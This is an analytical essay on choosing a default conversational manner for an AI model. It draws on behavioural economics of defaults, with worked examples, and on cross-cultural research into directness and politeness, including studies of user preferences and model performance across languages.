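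These figures suggest that few people had been using the menu, even when they were paying for access to better models. But they are daily shares, so more people may have selected a reasoning model occasionally. Curiosity about a new product may have added to the rise. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reports that Altman released the numbers while explaining tighter usage limits, so he had a reason to emphasise growing demand. The increase doesn't prove that the extra users wanted reasoning, since the software chose it for them.

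The other figure is about GPT-4o, whose warmth many users missed. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out, so most of the users counted couldn't have chosen it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Some of the model's admirers may also have switched to newer models set to the Friendly preset or to more warmth.

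A tiny share of users can still be a lot of people who care a great deal. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's weekly users, it is about 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting against the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so people who had gone out of their way to avoid the default influenced it for everyone else.

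### Why the best default may suit a minority

In 2003 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a rule of thumb for setting a default, which is to pick the option that the fewest people will change. It often works well, but it can fail badly when the people who keep the default have different tastes from those who change it.

Suppose 100 people use an assistant whose directness can be set from 0 to 10. Each person loses one point for every step between the directness they get and the directness they want. Sixty want 8 and can switch to it, but each loses one point by switching. The other 40 want 3 and never change a setting.

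| Default | Loss for the 60 who want 8 | Loss for the 40 who want 3 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 40 × 5 = 200 | 200 |
| 7 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 4 = 160 | 220 |
| 5 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | 140 |
| 3 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 0 | 60 |

A majority vote would choose 8, which is also the median person's favourite. But a default of 3 causes less than a third as much loss, because the 60 can easily get what they want and the 40 can't. A small concession can also do harm, because moving the default from 8 to 7 inconveniences the 60 as much as moving it to 3 would, and does little for the 40.

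Nobody leaves a default of 8, so Thaler and Sunstein's rule would select it. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2022) explain that the rule fails in such cases because it counts how many people leave and ignores the preferences of people who would stay under either default.

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) finds that, when switching costs are small, the rule comes close to the best result if those costs are unrelated to what people want. If they are related and there are only a few distinct options, the paper's remedy is to weight each person who stays with the default in proportion to that person's switching cost. In the example, if the 40 could switch at a cost of 1.5 each, a default of 8 would cost them 60 in total, the same as a default of 3 costs the majority. If switching costs them more than 1.5 each, 3 is the better default.

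The evidence from pensions is fairly favourable to the simple rule of choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, tested defaults under several explanations of why people stay with them. They concluded that following this rule does little harm even when another default would be better.

The choice of default depends a lot on whether people who want a gentler manner are less likely to change settings. That seems plausible if many people who prefer blunt answers are programmers who adjust every tool they use. But the people who fought to keep GPT-4o wanted warmth and were willing to go to some trouble for it, so a developer should measure the relationship rather than assume it.

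Carroll and colleagues add procrastination to the theory. In their model, changing a setting is more trouble on some days than others, so it makes sense to wait for a convenient moment. People who give too much weight to today's trouble keep waiting. A moderately unsuitable default can then do more harm than a terrible one, because people get rid of the terrible one at once. In the savings data, employees who wanted to save a larger share of their pay joined the plan sooner, which fits this account. Similarly, a user might replace an insulting persona on the first day but put up with a slightly long-winded one for years.

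### When the argument for the minority fails

The example assumes that all 60 people in the majority switch. Under a default of 3, each one who doesn't switch loses 5 points instead of 1. If only 25 of them switch, the total loss is 25 × 1 + 35 × 5 = 200, the same as under a default of 8. If fewer than 25 switch, the majority's choice is the better default.

Judging by the figures on model choice, real rates of switching could be well below that. If only five of the 100 people ever change a setting, and all five want 8, the 95 who keep the default still prefer 8 to 3 by 55 to 40. When hardly anyone switches, the default that suits the people who stay will usually be the one that won the vote. A default for the minority makes sense only if a large part of the majority uses the settings, and a default of 3 might discourage them from doing so if they take it as the developer's advice on how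 an assistant should speak.

The reason the 40 never switch matters too. Perhaps they have never noticed the menu. If a reminder would lead them to switch, at a loss of 1 point each, a default of 8 with a reminder loses 40 points, plus perhaps 10 more for interrupting all 100 people. That is still better than a default of 3, which loses 60. But some of the 40 may have trouble switching, for example because the menu works badly with a screen reader. A reminder won't help them, so the developer should fix the menu or choose the default with them in mind.

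Goldin and Reck treat this as the central difficulty. People behave as if leaving a default had a certain cost, but the real burden may be much smaller. Goldin and Reck cite two studies of health insurance in which people acted as if switching plans cost thousands of dollars. Once the researchers allowed for inattention, the estimate fell to hundreds.

Badly fitting presets also weaken the argument. The majority in the example can switch to exactly 8, but ChatGPT's presets combine directness with other traits. Candid pairs blunt feedback with encouragement, Cynical adds sarcasm, and Efficient also shortens answers. Someone who wants ordinary answers with franker criticism may find that none fits. If the nearest preset is 2 points away from what the 60 want, switching leaves each of them with a loss of 3, and a default of 3 produces a total loss of 180. If it is 2.5 points away, the total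 is 210, and a default of 8 becomes better. A developer who wants to set the default for people who never switch therefore has to give everyone else good alternatives.

Finally, people may come to like the default they are given. Suppose the 40 get a default of 8 and their ideal gradually moves from 3 towards 8. Once their ideal passes 6.5, their total loss is below 60 and there is no longer a case for a default of 3. An assistant's style may even influence how its users write, which would make that style feel more natural to them.

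A developer shouldn't rely on people getting used to the default, because that could make almost any default look like a success. The four-week trial suggested earlier, which assigns personas at random, can show whether people come to like one persona much more than the others. If they do, and are also better off for using it, that counts in its favour.

### Why silence is not consent

If 95% of users have kept the default, a developer can't conclude that 95% approve of it. In the example, more people keep the worse default. All 100 people keep a default of 8, and the total loss is 200, whereas only 40 keep a default of 3, and the total loss is 60.

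In Goldin and Reck's model, if someone keeps the default, we can infer only that the gain from switching seems to them smaller than the trouble. If the trouble seems tiny, they must be fairly content with the default. If they don't know that the setting exists, we can't infer what they want from their keeping it. Other people mean to change the setting but keep putting it off, assume that the developer knows best, or can't override an employer's instructions.

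Changing the default is better evidence of what a user wants than keeping it, but the people who change it aren't typical. They know where the settings are and care enough to use them, and they are probably also the people who post in forums and click feedback buttons. A developer who listens mainly to them will learn least about the people who never change the default, even though those people depend on it most.

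The developer therefore has to ask people who keep the default what they prefer. A random sample should include users who have never opened the settings, and the developer should pay participants for their time so that busy people take part. During the four-week trial, the developer can also record who changes a setting and compare their rankings with everyone else's. Asking people whether they expect to switch is a poor substitute for recording who does, because many who intend to switch never will.

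If people who keep the default and people who switch want the same persona, the persona that won the vote should remain the default. If they want different ones, the developer can use observed switching rates to calculate the loss under each. The developer should announce this rule before the vote. Otherwise, users who voted for a direct assistant and got a gentle one would have good reason to think the developer had ignored them.

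### Asking everyone at first use

A developer could avoid interpreting silence by making everyone choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial company that did this with its savings plan, though not as an experiment. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join, and only about 5% failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with a phone line that people could call to enrol.

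Carroll and colleagues compared employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998. The form raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. People who had to choose immediately picked an average savings rate similar to the one that employees under the phone system took up to 30 months to reach. The deadline didn't seem to make their choices more haphazard. The company improved the plan in other ways when it introduced the phone line, so the form's true effect may have been larger.

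Most employees have some idea of what they can afford to save, but few people new to an assistant know how "Candid" will feel after a hundred answers. According to Carroll and colleagues, requiring a choice works best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate, but a default is better when they know little about the options. Users' disagreement about an assistant's manner is therefore a reason to ask them to choose, though newcomers' inexperience is a reason to wait before asking.

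Whether it is worth asking users to choose also depends on how much of the loss from switching is real. If all 40 people who never switch want a directness of 3, a default of 3 is always better than making everyone choose, because it gives those 40 what they want without any effort. Suppose instead that 20 of them want 1 and 20 want 5. Any default from 1 to 5 then loses them 80 points in total, on top of whatever the majority loses by switching.

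| What choosing really costs | Best default | Making everyone choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for each of the 100 people | 60 × 0.1 + 80 = 86 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| 1 for each of the 60, 8 for each of the 40 | 60 × 1 + 80 = 140 | 60 × 1 + 40 × 8 = 380 |

Making everyone choose is by far the best policy in the first row, but in the second it is worse than any default on the scale. Goldin and Reck prove the general version of this result, which is that requiring a choice can be the best policy or the worst, depending on how much of the apparent cost is real. In one company's pension data, they put the dividing line at 8% of the apparent cost, about $160 for the median employee. If the real cost was lower than that, the company should have made everyone choose, and if it was higher, the best policy was the default that the fewest people opted out of.

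Asking every user of an assistant to choose a persona takes little of each person's time, but the total is large. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, so a question that takes each of them 30 seconds would use more than 8 million hours. That could still be worthwhile. Suppose one user in ten would choose a terser persona and save five seconds on each of ten answers a week. Asking ten people takes 300 seconds, and the one who switches saves 50 seconds a week, so the time saved matches the time spent asking after six weeks. If only one user in 200 would switch, it takes more than two years.

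Some people will tap the first option just to get to their answer, and may then never change it. The developer can reduce this problem by asking users to choose after about ten conversations instead of at the start. It could show them three answers to a request they have already made, each in a different style, in random order and with none selected in advance. Users should be able to skip the question and see it again later.

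A developer shouldn't try to force users to choose by making the default unpleasant, because some would certainly keep it anyway. Goldin and Reck note a warning from Bernheim and colleagues that penalising people for keeping a default can do great harm when this happens.

Guessing what users prefer takes less effort than asking them. An assistant that remembers earlier chats could notice that a user keeps requesting shorter answers and offer to make that permanent. This would help people who complain in conversation but never open a menu. It would do less for those who dislike the assistant's manner but say nothing. If the assistant adjusted its manner without telling the user, a wrong guess would be hard for them to correct.

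The developer can put the question to a random 10,000 new users and use their answers to improve the default for everyone else. It should pay particular attention to those who skip the question, because they are the most likely to keep the default. It could use a short paid survey to find out what they would have chosen.

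## What is known about cultural differences in directness and politeness

A developer who can't count on users to change the default may be tempted to use their location to guess what they want. The assistant would then point out the two spelling mistakes bluntly to an applicant in Tel Aviv and gently to one in Tokyo. Linguists have studied cultural differences in directness since the 1970s, mostly by comparing how people make requests of one another. Far fewer researchers have asked what people in different countries want from a machine.

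### Face and the five ways to handle an unwelcome message

The most influential theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published it in 1978 and reissued it as a book in 1987. They started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the public self-image that people try to protect in themselves and others. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Brown and Levinson called a remark that threatens either kind of face a face-threatening act. *Indirectness* (Ruytenbeek, 2024) gives an example of each. "You did a terrible presentation" damages the listener's positive face, and "Shut the door" threatens negative face by pressing the listener to do something.

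They described five ways to handle one. For the cover letter, these might be:

1. Say it outright: "Two words are misspelt."
2. Say it with approval or friendliness (positive politeness): "You've chosen good examples. Let's fix two misspelt words."
3. Say it but leave the person a way out (negative politeness): "You might want to correct two misspelt words before sending this."
4. Hint: "Some employers are strict about spelling."
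5. Say nothing.

An assistant that has to tell the applicant about the mistakes can't stay silent, and the applicant might miss a hint. So for anything important, a default persona can use only the first three options.

Brown and Levinson argued that people become more cautious as an act becomes weightier, and they gave a formula for the weight:

weight = social distance + the listener's power over the speaker + the size of the imposition

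If each part is scored from 1 to 5, asking a close friend for a pen might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while asking a new boss for a loan might score 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. People in two countries may give the same request different scores because their cultures differ.

The formula gives no prediction for an assistant until someone decides what role the assistant is playing, because its scores are hard to assign. A user seems to hold all the power because they can close the window at any moment, but the same user may be relying on the assistant to explain a biopsy result. The assistant also isn't clearly a stranger or a friend.

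### Objections from Japan and China

Brown and Levinson presented their theory as universal, but linguists of East Asian languages disagreed. In 1988 Yoshiko Matsumoto argued that Japanese speakers are less concerned with defending personal territory than with acknowledging their place in relation to others. A Japanese speaker has to choose a verb form that suits the relationship even when a remark threatens nobody's face, such as "Today is Saturday."

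Sachiko Ide made a similar case in 1989 with the concept of *wakimae*, often translated as discernment. The speaker uses the form the situation calls for instead of picking a strategy to achieve a goal. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes how this works in Japanese offices, where people continually assess rank and relationship and adjust their wording to match.

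In 1990, Yueguo Gu objected to Brown and Levinson's account, under which pressing a guest to stay for dinner after the guest has declined is an imposition. Gu argued that Chinese speakers ordinarily see it as polite, because politeness in Chinese includes moral expectations such as modesty and warmth towards others.

The Japanese case matters most to a developer because a Japanese-speaking assistant has to choose a level of formality in almost every sentence, while an English-speaking one can state a plain fact without showing its relationship to the user. A Japanese default therefore needs a policy on formality for good news and neutral facts as well as for criticism.

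Despite these differences, politeness may have common features across languages. In *Politeness*, Leech and Larina propose one general account that covers English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Russian and allows for large differences in degree, though they describe their evidence as limited.

### Hall's contrast and the weak evidence for ranking countries

In the 1970s, the anthropologist Edward Hall introduced the well-known distinction between high-context communication, in which people rely on shared background to convey much of their meaning, and low-context communication, in which they put their meaning into words. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, an American asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal doubt by saying that it is possible. An American who takes that answer literally will expect the report by 5 p.m.

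The contrast between high-context and low-context communication is useful for describing two ways to communicate, but the evidence for ranking countries by it is poor. Textbooks often rank them anyway, typically with Japan near the high-context end and the German-speaking countries near the low-context end. In 2008, Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles on business and technical communication and found that researchers had tested few of the claims they drew from Hall. The existing tests often failed to support those claims, particularly the ones about directness. In 2011, Markus Kittler and colleagues reviewed studies that classified countries as high-context or low-context and judged that most of the classifications rested on inadequate evidence.

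A developer who set directness by a country's place in such a ranking would therefore be relying on the least-supported part of Hall's work. The developer would also be wrong to treat all conversations in a country alike, since two old friends in Munich can leave most things unsaid and a Japanese instruction manual still has to spell out every step.

### Why the most indirect request is not the most polite

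In the 1980s, the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka tested whether people consider more indirect requests more polite. She asked speakers of Hebrew and English to rate different ways of making a request for both indirectness and politeness.

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka reports that hints were by far the most indirect requests, with average scores of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventionally indirect requests, such as "Can you open the window?", averaged 3.0 and 2.7, because everyone recognises them as requests. Yet speakers of both languages judged these conventional forms the most polite, ahead of hints, and rated blunt requests as impolite.

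Blum-Kulka's explanation is that listeners value clarity as well as consideration. "Can you open the window?" shows consideration and takes no effort to understand. "It's stuffy in here" imposes on the listener, who has to work out whether the speaker wants something.

The two groups differed on hints, which Americans rated as more polite than Israelis did. Blum-Kulka connected this with the Israeli ideal of *dugri*, or straight talk, which people associate with sincerity, naturalness and solidarity. Brown and Levinson had already written that sincere disapproval may be less threatening where sincerity is a norm. Blum-Kulka left open whether clarity is part of politeness everywhere or only matters more in some cultures. In Korean, too, hints aren't reliably polite, and people can find a plain "I want you to do this" both direct and polite.

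Ruytenbeek reports the same pattern in several other languages, and adds that very elaborate indirectness can seem overpolite, which people dislike. Ruytenbeek also lists reasons for being indirect other than courtesy. A hint lets the speaker deny having said anything, as when someone offers a bribe, and it can create closeness because the speaker trusts the listener to understand. Neither is a good reason for an assistant to hint. If it hints at a problem with a contract to avoid committing to a clear judgement, the developer benefits and the user bears the risk.

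Making the default persona less direct therefore won't reliably make it more polite. A reply such as "Could you correct these two words before you send it?" is considerate and makes clear what is wrong. A vaguer reply is less useful and may also seem less polite.

Researchers use "direct" to mean different things. In work on requests, it usually means how plainly a speaker expresses what they want, but in work on complaints it can also include how hurtful the words are. Ruytenbeek cites a scale that ranks "You are really mean" as more direct than "You have ruined my blouse", although only the second names the problem.

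Studies of chatbots sometimes use "direct" to mean brief. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly chatbot or a "direct" one, which gave short answers without encouragement or small talk. People who used the friendly version were more satisfied and succeeded more often, though those who read written instructions instead did best. This is evidence for warmth and support in a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether people want criticism stated outright. Developers who ask users how direct an assistant should be ought to show them examples, because different users could take "direct" to mean clear, harsh or short.

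### How much requests differ between languages

The best-known attempt to measure these differences is the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, whose results Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published in 1989. Students filled in a missing line in short written scenes, so that speakers of different languages made the same request in the same situation. In a comparison of five groups, direct requests made up roughly 40% of the answers in Argentinian Spanish, a third in Hebrew and a tenth in Australian English, with Canadian French and German in between.

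Conventionally indirect requests, such as "Could you...?", were the most common type in all five groups. Argentinian students were about four times as likely as Australian students to make a direct request, but they too usually asked indirectly.

Chalupnik, in *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, lists Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew as languages whose speakers use direct requests more often. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, compared requests in English, German, Polish and Russian. Earlier work had described direct requests as central in Polish and Russian, while conventionally indirect ones are the most frequent in English and German. But in Ogiermann's scenario, speakers of all four languages largely agreed on a conventionally indirect form. They differed more in the small words and grammatical forms they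 used to soften it. A developer who translates a polite English reply word for word into Polish may therefore soften it in the wrong way, even if the sentence type is right.

These findings have limited relevance to an assistant. Many of the studies asked students to write what they would say, which may differ from what they actually say. They also concentrated on requests, in which one person wants something from another, whereas an assistant mostly informs and advises. "Correct these two words" is phrased as a command, but it benefits the person who receives it, and few people find the instructions in a recipe rude. Researchers have also studied some languages more than others, and Ruytenbeek calls the work on indirectness across languages "far from systematic".

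### How much people differ within a country

Even a real average difference between countries can be a poor guide to any one person. In 2016, Vasyl Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled 558 studies of cultural values, with data from 32 countries, and estimated that about 80% of the variation in these values lies within countries.

If values follow a bell curve and two countries differ by a typical amount, a random person from the higher-scoring country will outscore a random person from the lower-scoring one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ. Someone who uses nationality alone to guess which of the two people scores higher will therefore be wrong nearly a third of the time.

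The 80% figure is about values such as individualism, not manner of speaking, and there seems to be no comparable estimate for directness. The figure is consistent with the survey behind Community Alignment, which found that preferences varied widely within each of its five countries.

There is also plenty of variation among people who share a language. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 conversations in which native English speakers from Britain and the United States cooked with the help of a chat assistant, secretly operated by a person. The researchers sorted the cooks into four groups by how they wrote:

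| Style | People | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-efficient | 16 | "next" |
| Engagement-seeking | 6 | "Do I need to remove the zest?" |
| Polite and engaged | 7 | "Thanks, next step please" |
| Hyper-polite | 1 | "I'm ready for the next step" |

Thirty people are too few to estimate how common each style is, and the way someone writes to an assistant may not match how they want it to answer. But a single default for English speakers would have to serve all four groups.

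Elsweiler and colleagues also summarise research on differences between and within countries that share a language. Britons use "please" routinely, while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other. British students tend to write to lecturers deferentially, and Australian students tend to write as if to an equal. In German, age affects how directly people make requests. A developer who treats all speakers of English or German as one culture will miss these differences.

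### Whether people want the same manners from a machine

People talk to machines somewhat differently than they talk to each other. Coelho et al. (2026) had native German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either another person or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. With the robot, participants used more commands and more conventional forms such as "Can you...?" With a person, they asked more questions and softened their requests in more varied ways.

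Elsweiler and colleagues cite research in which users valued politeness in an assistant but were often more direct themselves to save time. The people who gave the robot orders may therefore not have wanted orders in return. A developer can't infer how users want an assistant to speak solely from how they speak to it.

In the most relevant study, *What Causes the Differences in Communication Styles?* (2018), Miehle, Minker and Ultes recruited 339 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Poland, Russia and Spain. Participants read, in their own language, three conversations with an imaginary assistant called Kristina. At each turn they picked one of four replies, each either direct or indirect and either short or long. For example, when asked about the weather, Kristina could reply "It will rain" (direct and short) or "You should take an umbrella" (indirect and short).

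Kristina had a different role in each conversation. As a companion, she chatted about the weather and the user's mood. As an expert, she explained how to bathe a baby, and as a personal assistant, she looked up the sleeping habits of someone in the user's care.

| Choices by | Direct | Long |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 67% | 73% |
| Germany | 65% | 68% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 73% |
| Poland | 68% | 71% |
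| Russia | 67% | 73% |
| Spain | 67% | 82% |
| Companion | 74% | 73% |
| Expert | 51% | 86% |
| Personal assistant | 70% | 66% |

The countries differed by 3 percentage points on directness, which wasn't statistically significant, while the three roles differed by 23 points. Across all 4,068 choices, the country accounts for about 0.04% of the variation in directness and the conversation for about 4%. Most of the rest comes from differences between individuals, differences from one reply to the next, or chance. However, Spanish participants picked the longer replies noticeably more often than German participants did.

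In research on requests, Poles and Russians have a reputation for being more direct than Britons and Germans, but here they wanted almost exactly the same directness from an assistant. Perhaps the norms for asking a favour don't apply when a machine passes on information.

There are reasons for caution, though. "You should take an umbrella" counts as indirect because the listener has to infer that it will rain, but it is clear advice. A parent who wants to know how to bathe a baby may prefer advice to a bare fact, which could explain why direct replies did so much worse with the expert. Each role also had its own topic, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of role and topic. None of the replies criticized something the user had done, and face matters most when there is criticism.

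Miehle and colleagues chose five European cultures they considered fairly similar. An earlier study by members of the same research group compared Germany with Japan and did find differences in what people wanted from a spoken assistant. Some of those differences didn't match what models of human culture predict.

### Larger differences between China and the United States

Comparisons of China with the United States show bigger gaps, but on a different question. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one future AI system, such as a system to manage a home, support a team or protect wildlife, and described their ideal version of it. The researchers expected European Americans to want control over AI because they tend to see a person as separate from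 the environment. They expected Chinese participants to want more connection with AI because they tend to see people and their surroundings as linked.

| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that keeps a personal connection | 21% | 36% | 66% |
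| Prefer AI that has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |

The results broadly fit the prediction, and they held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Group membership explained 5% of the variation in how much people valued control, 17% in how much they valued connection, and 33% in a combined measure of how active and independent the AI should be. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would value connection more than a randomly chosen European American about 79% of the time. This is a much stronger association than any Miehle and colleagues found between country and directness.

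The table also shows a substantial difference within one country. On connection, African Americans scored 0.52 points higher than European Americans and 0.68 lower than the Chinese participants, so a single "American" figure would describe neither American group well.

Ge and colleagues didn't ask how people want an AI to speak. Someone who wants a personal connection with an AI may want it to be gentle, or as frank as a close friend. The samples were small and came from online panels, and the participants imagined systems that didn't exist. The researchers also warn that what people say they want may not predict how they behave with a real product. The findings give a developer a reason to test a warmer persona in China, but not to assume that Chinese users want less direct advice.

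A more recent experiment, reported in *AI chatbots in mental Health* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used actual ChatGPT answers to compare how people in the United States and China reacted to chatbot conversations about anxiety and depression. The 394 American and 401 Chinese participants each read one transcript, according to *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers varied whether ChatGPT used emojis, whether the user shared feelings or asked practical questions, and whether there was one exchange or several.

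American participants thought the information was worse when it came with emojis. When the user in the transcript had shared painful feelings, emojis also made the Americans less willing to use such a service. The Americans rated longer conversations higher on every measure. Chinese participants gave higher ratings overall, and their ratings were the same in every version.

Chinese users may still mind emojis despite this result. Many of the Chinese participants gave scores at or near the top of the scale, which left little room for a better version to score higher and may have hidden small differences. ChatGPT had also written longer and more detailed answers in Chinese, but the researchers replaced these with translations of the English ones to keep the two sets comparable, so Chinese participants weren't judging the manner ChatGPT would have used with them. The American result is more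 useful because it suggests leaving emojis out of replies to people in distress, at least in the United States.

### How well models follow local rules of politeness

A developer who adapts the default to local norms needs a model that can follow them. One demanding test is *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in Iran in which people often say things they don't mean literally. When a taxi driver says "be my guest", the passenger should insist on paying.

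In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 role-play scenes to test whether models know these rules. Taarof was the right response in 70% of the scenes. In the rest it would have been out of place, as when someone turns down a traditional drink that a colleague has brought for everyone. The researchers gave the scenes to five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and gave 30 of them to 33 people.

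| | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models, in English | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models did about as well as people who had no Iranian background. They did better on the same scenes in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 37% to 69% on the scenes that called for taarof, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. Removing the mention of Iran from the English scenes made little difference to the larger models, so their responses seem to have depended much more on the language than on the country. An Iranian who writes to an assistant in English may therefore get American manners even after saying where they live.

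An automatic classifier labelled 84% of Llama 3's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations, so a general measure of politeness would not have revealed the problem. Typical failures were accepting an offer straight away or making a request too directly. Further training on suitable and unsuitable replies improved Llama 3's results considerably, so a developer can fix some of these failures once native speakers have supplied examples.

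These five models date from 2024, and today's models may do much better. More importantly, the models were playing Iranian passengers, employees and guests. Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't ask whether Iranians want an assistant to practise taarof with them. Someone who thanks an assistant for a recipe may not want it to protest that the recipe was nothing. The assistant still needs to know the custom when it drafts a message to an Iranian host, however it speaks to the person who asked for the draft.

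Even in English, models don't soften things the way people do. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked people and three models to give feedback on performances, such as a poor piano recital. The models hedged and used indirect language too often, including where people would give a compliment or show interest. In a multiple-choice version, when the goal was only to inform someone about a bad performance, people tended to pick "was bad", while models sometimes chose a softer phrase. Yet when 156 evaluators compared free-form replies, they preferred the models' in 66% of trials. People can like receiving replies phrased in ways they wouldn't use themselves, which is another reason to ask users what they prefer instead of copying human speech.

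Users' manners also affect the answers they get. For *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and colleagues collected 22,500 answers from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish at five levels of politeness. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but not consistently. In simulated cooking conversations, Elsweiler and colleagues found that users who asked engaged questions got replies up to 90% longer than those who typed curt commands.

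A developer who tests a default persona with only one style of prompt will therefore get an incomplete picture of it. If Hindi speakers get weaker answers when they write bluntly, that is a fault in the model, and choosing a different persona for them won't fix it. These studies used prompts and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect needs checking on the model the developer plans to release.

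### What nobody has tested

Most of the evidence on what manner people want from an assistant comes from Europe, the United States and East Asia. No large study appears to have shown people in countries such as Nigeria, India, Indonesia, Egypt and Brazil the same advice at several levels of directness and asked which they prefer. The work on Persian and Hindi covers what models can do, not what users want. Nor has anyone compared preferences between countries that share a language, such as Spain and Argentina or Britain and India, although a default for each language would treat them alike.

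Miehle and colleagues tested neutral information, Ge and colleagues tested general wishes, and Lee and colleagues tested emojis and conversation length. None of them measured how people in different countries want an assistant to tell them that their work isn't good enough, which is the comparison closest to the cover letter. People may agree on how they want to hear a weather forecast but disagree on how they want to hear criticism of their work.

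The study suggested earlier, with 600 people in each of ten languages, could fill part of this gap. If about two thirds of people prefer the more direct of two replies, as in Europe, that sample would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points between two languages. It could miss a smaller difference, but with a difference of 5 points, the majority would still prefer the same reply in both languages. The developer would have to choose the languages carefully, because the ten with the most users might not include any African languages.

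## Deciding between one default for the world and several

OpenAI has said that it might define several defaults. Country is only one of the things a default could vary with, and a developer has four main designs to choose from or combine:

- **One world default.** The job applicant with two spelling mistakes gets the same manner everywhere.
- **Locale defaults.** Each country or language has its own default persona.
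- **A default that adapts to the task.** The assistant is brisk about a cover letter and gentle about a biopsy result, wherever the user lives.
- **A default that adapts to how the user writes.** Someone who types "ready to send?" gets a short reply, and someone who writes three courteous paragraphs gets a more courteous one.

### How much each design could gain

Suppose people rate how direct they want the assistant to be on a range of tasks, from 0 to 10, and the variance of their ratings (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4.0. A single default set at the mean then misses what people want by about 2 points, the square root of 4.0. Squaring makes a 4-point miss count 16 times as much as a 1-point miss, which is reasonable if people barely mind small misses but resent large ones.

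Varying the default by country accounts for the variance in users' preferences between countries, and varying it by task accounts for the variance between tasks. If countries explain 10% of the variance and tasks explain 30%, for example, varying the default by task accounts for three times as much.

| Design | Variance removed | Average squared mismatch | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world default | 0% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
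| Locale defaults | 10% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Adapting to the task | 30% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Locale and task together, if their effects add up | 40% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Adapting to how the user writes, if writing and wishes correlate at 0.5 | 25% | 3.0 | 1.7 |

These shares are illustrative. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) reports that about 20% of the variation in cultural values is between countries, a share that would cut the mismatch to 3.2. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* cites another analysis, in which countries explained only a small percentage of the variation. In the experiment with the imaginary assistant Kristina, the conversation explained about a hundred times as much of the variation in directness as the country did.

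To replace the made-up shares with real ones, a developer needs people in many countries to rate the same answers at several levels of directness, on several tasks. Each person should rate some answers twice, so that the developer can allow for careless ratings. The developer should then repeat the calculation for people who never change a setting, since everyone else can correct a mismatch themselves. The data that Zhang and colleagues collected cover values rather than directness, as does *PLURAL* (2026), which has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

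### One default for the world

A single default is predictable and treats everyone alike. Colleagues in Seoul and Madrid who ask the same question get answers in the same manner, and the developer can test one persona thoroughly and doesn't have to guess where users come from. The default has to be a policy that native speakers put into each language, rather than a single text, because a French version has to choose between *tu* and *vous*.

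The main danger is that the world default turns out to be American. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate how acceptable 15 everyday behaviours are in 10 situations. When the request named no society, three of the models gave answers that were closest, out of 90 societies, to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was second closest. The answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in a survey, so the models were falling back on their own picture of America. A developer who lets the model set the assistant's manner therefore shouldn't expect it to reflect a world average.

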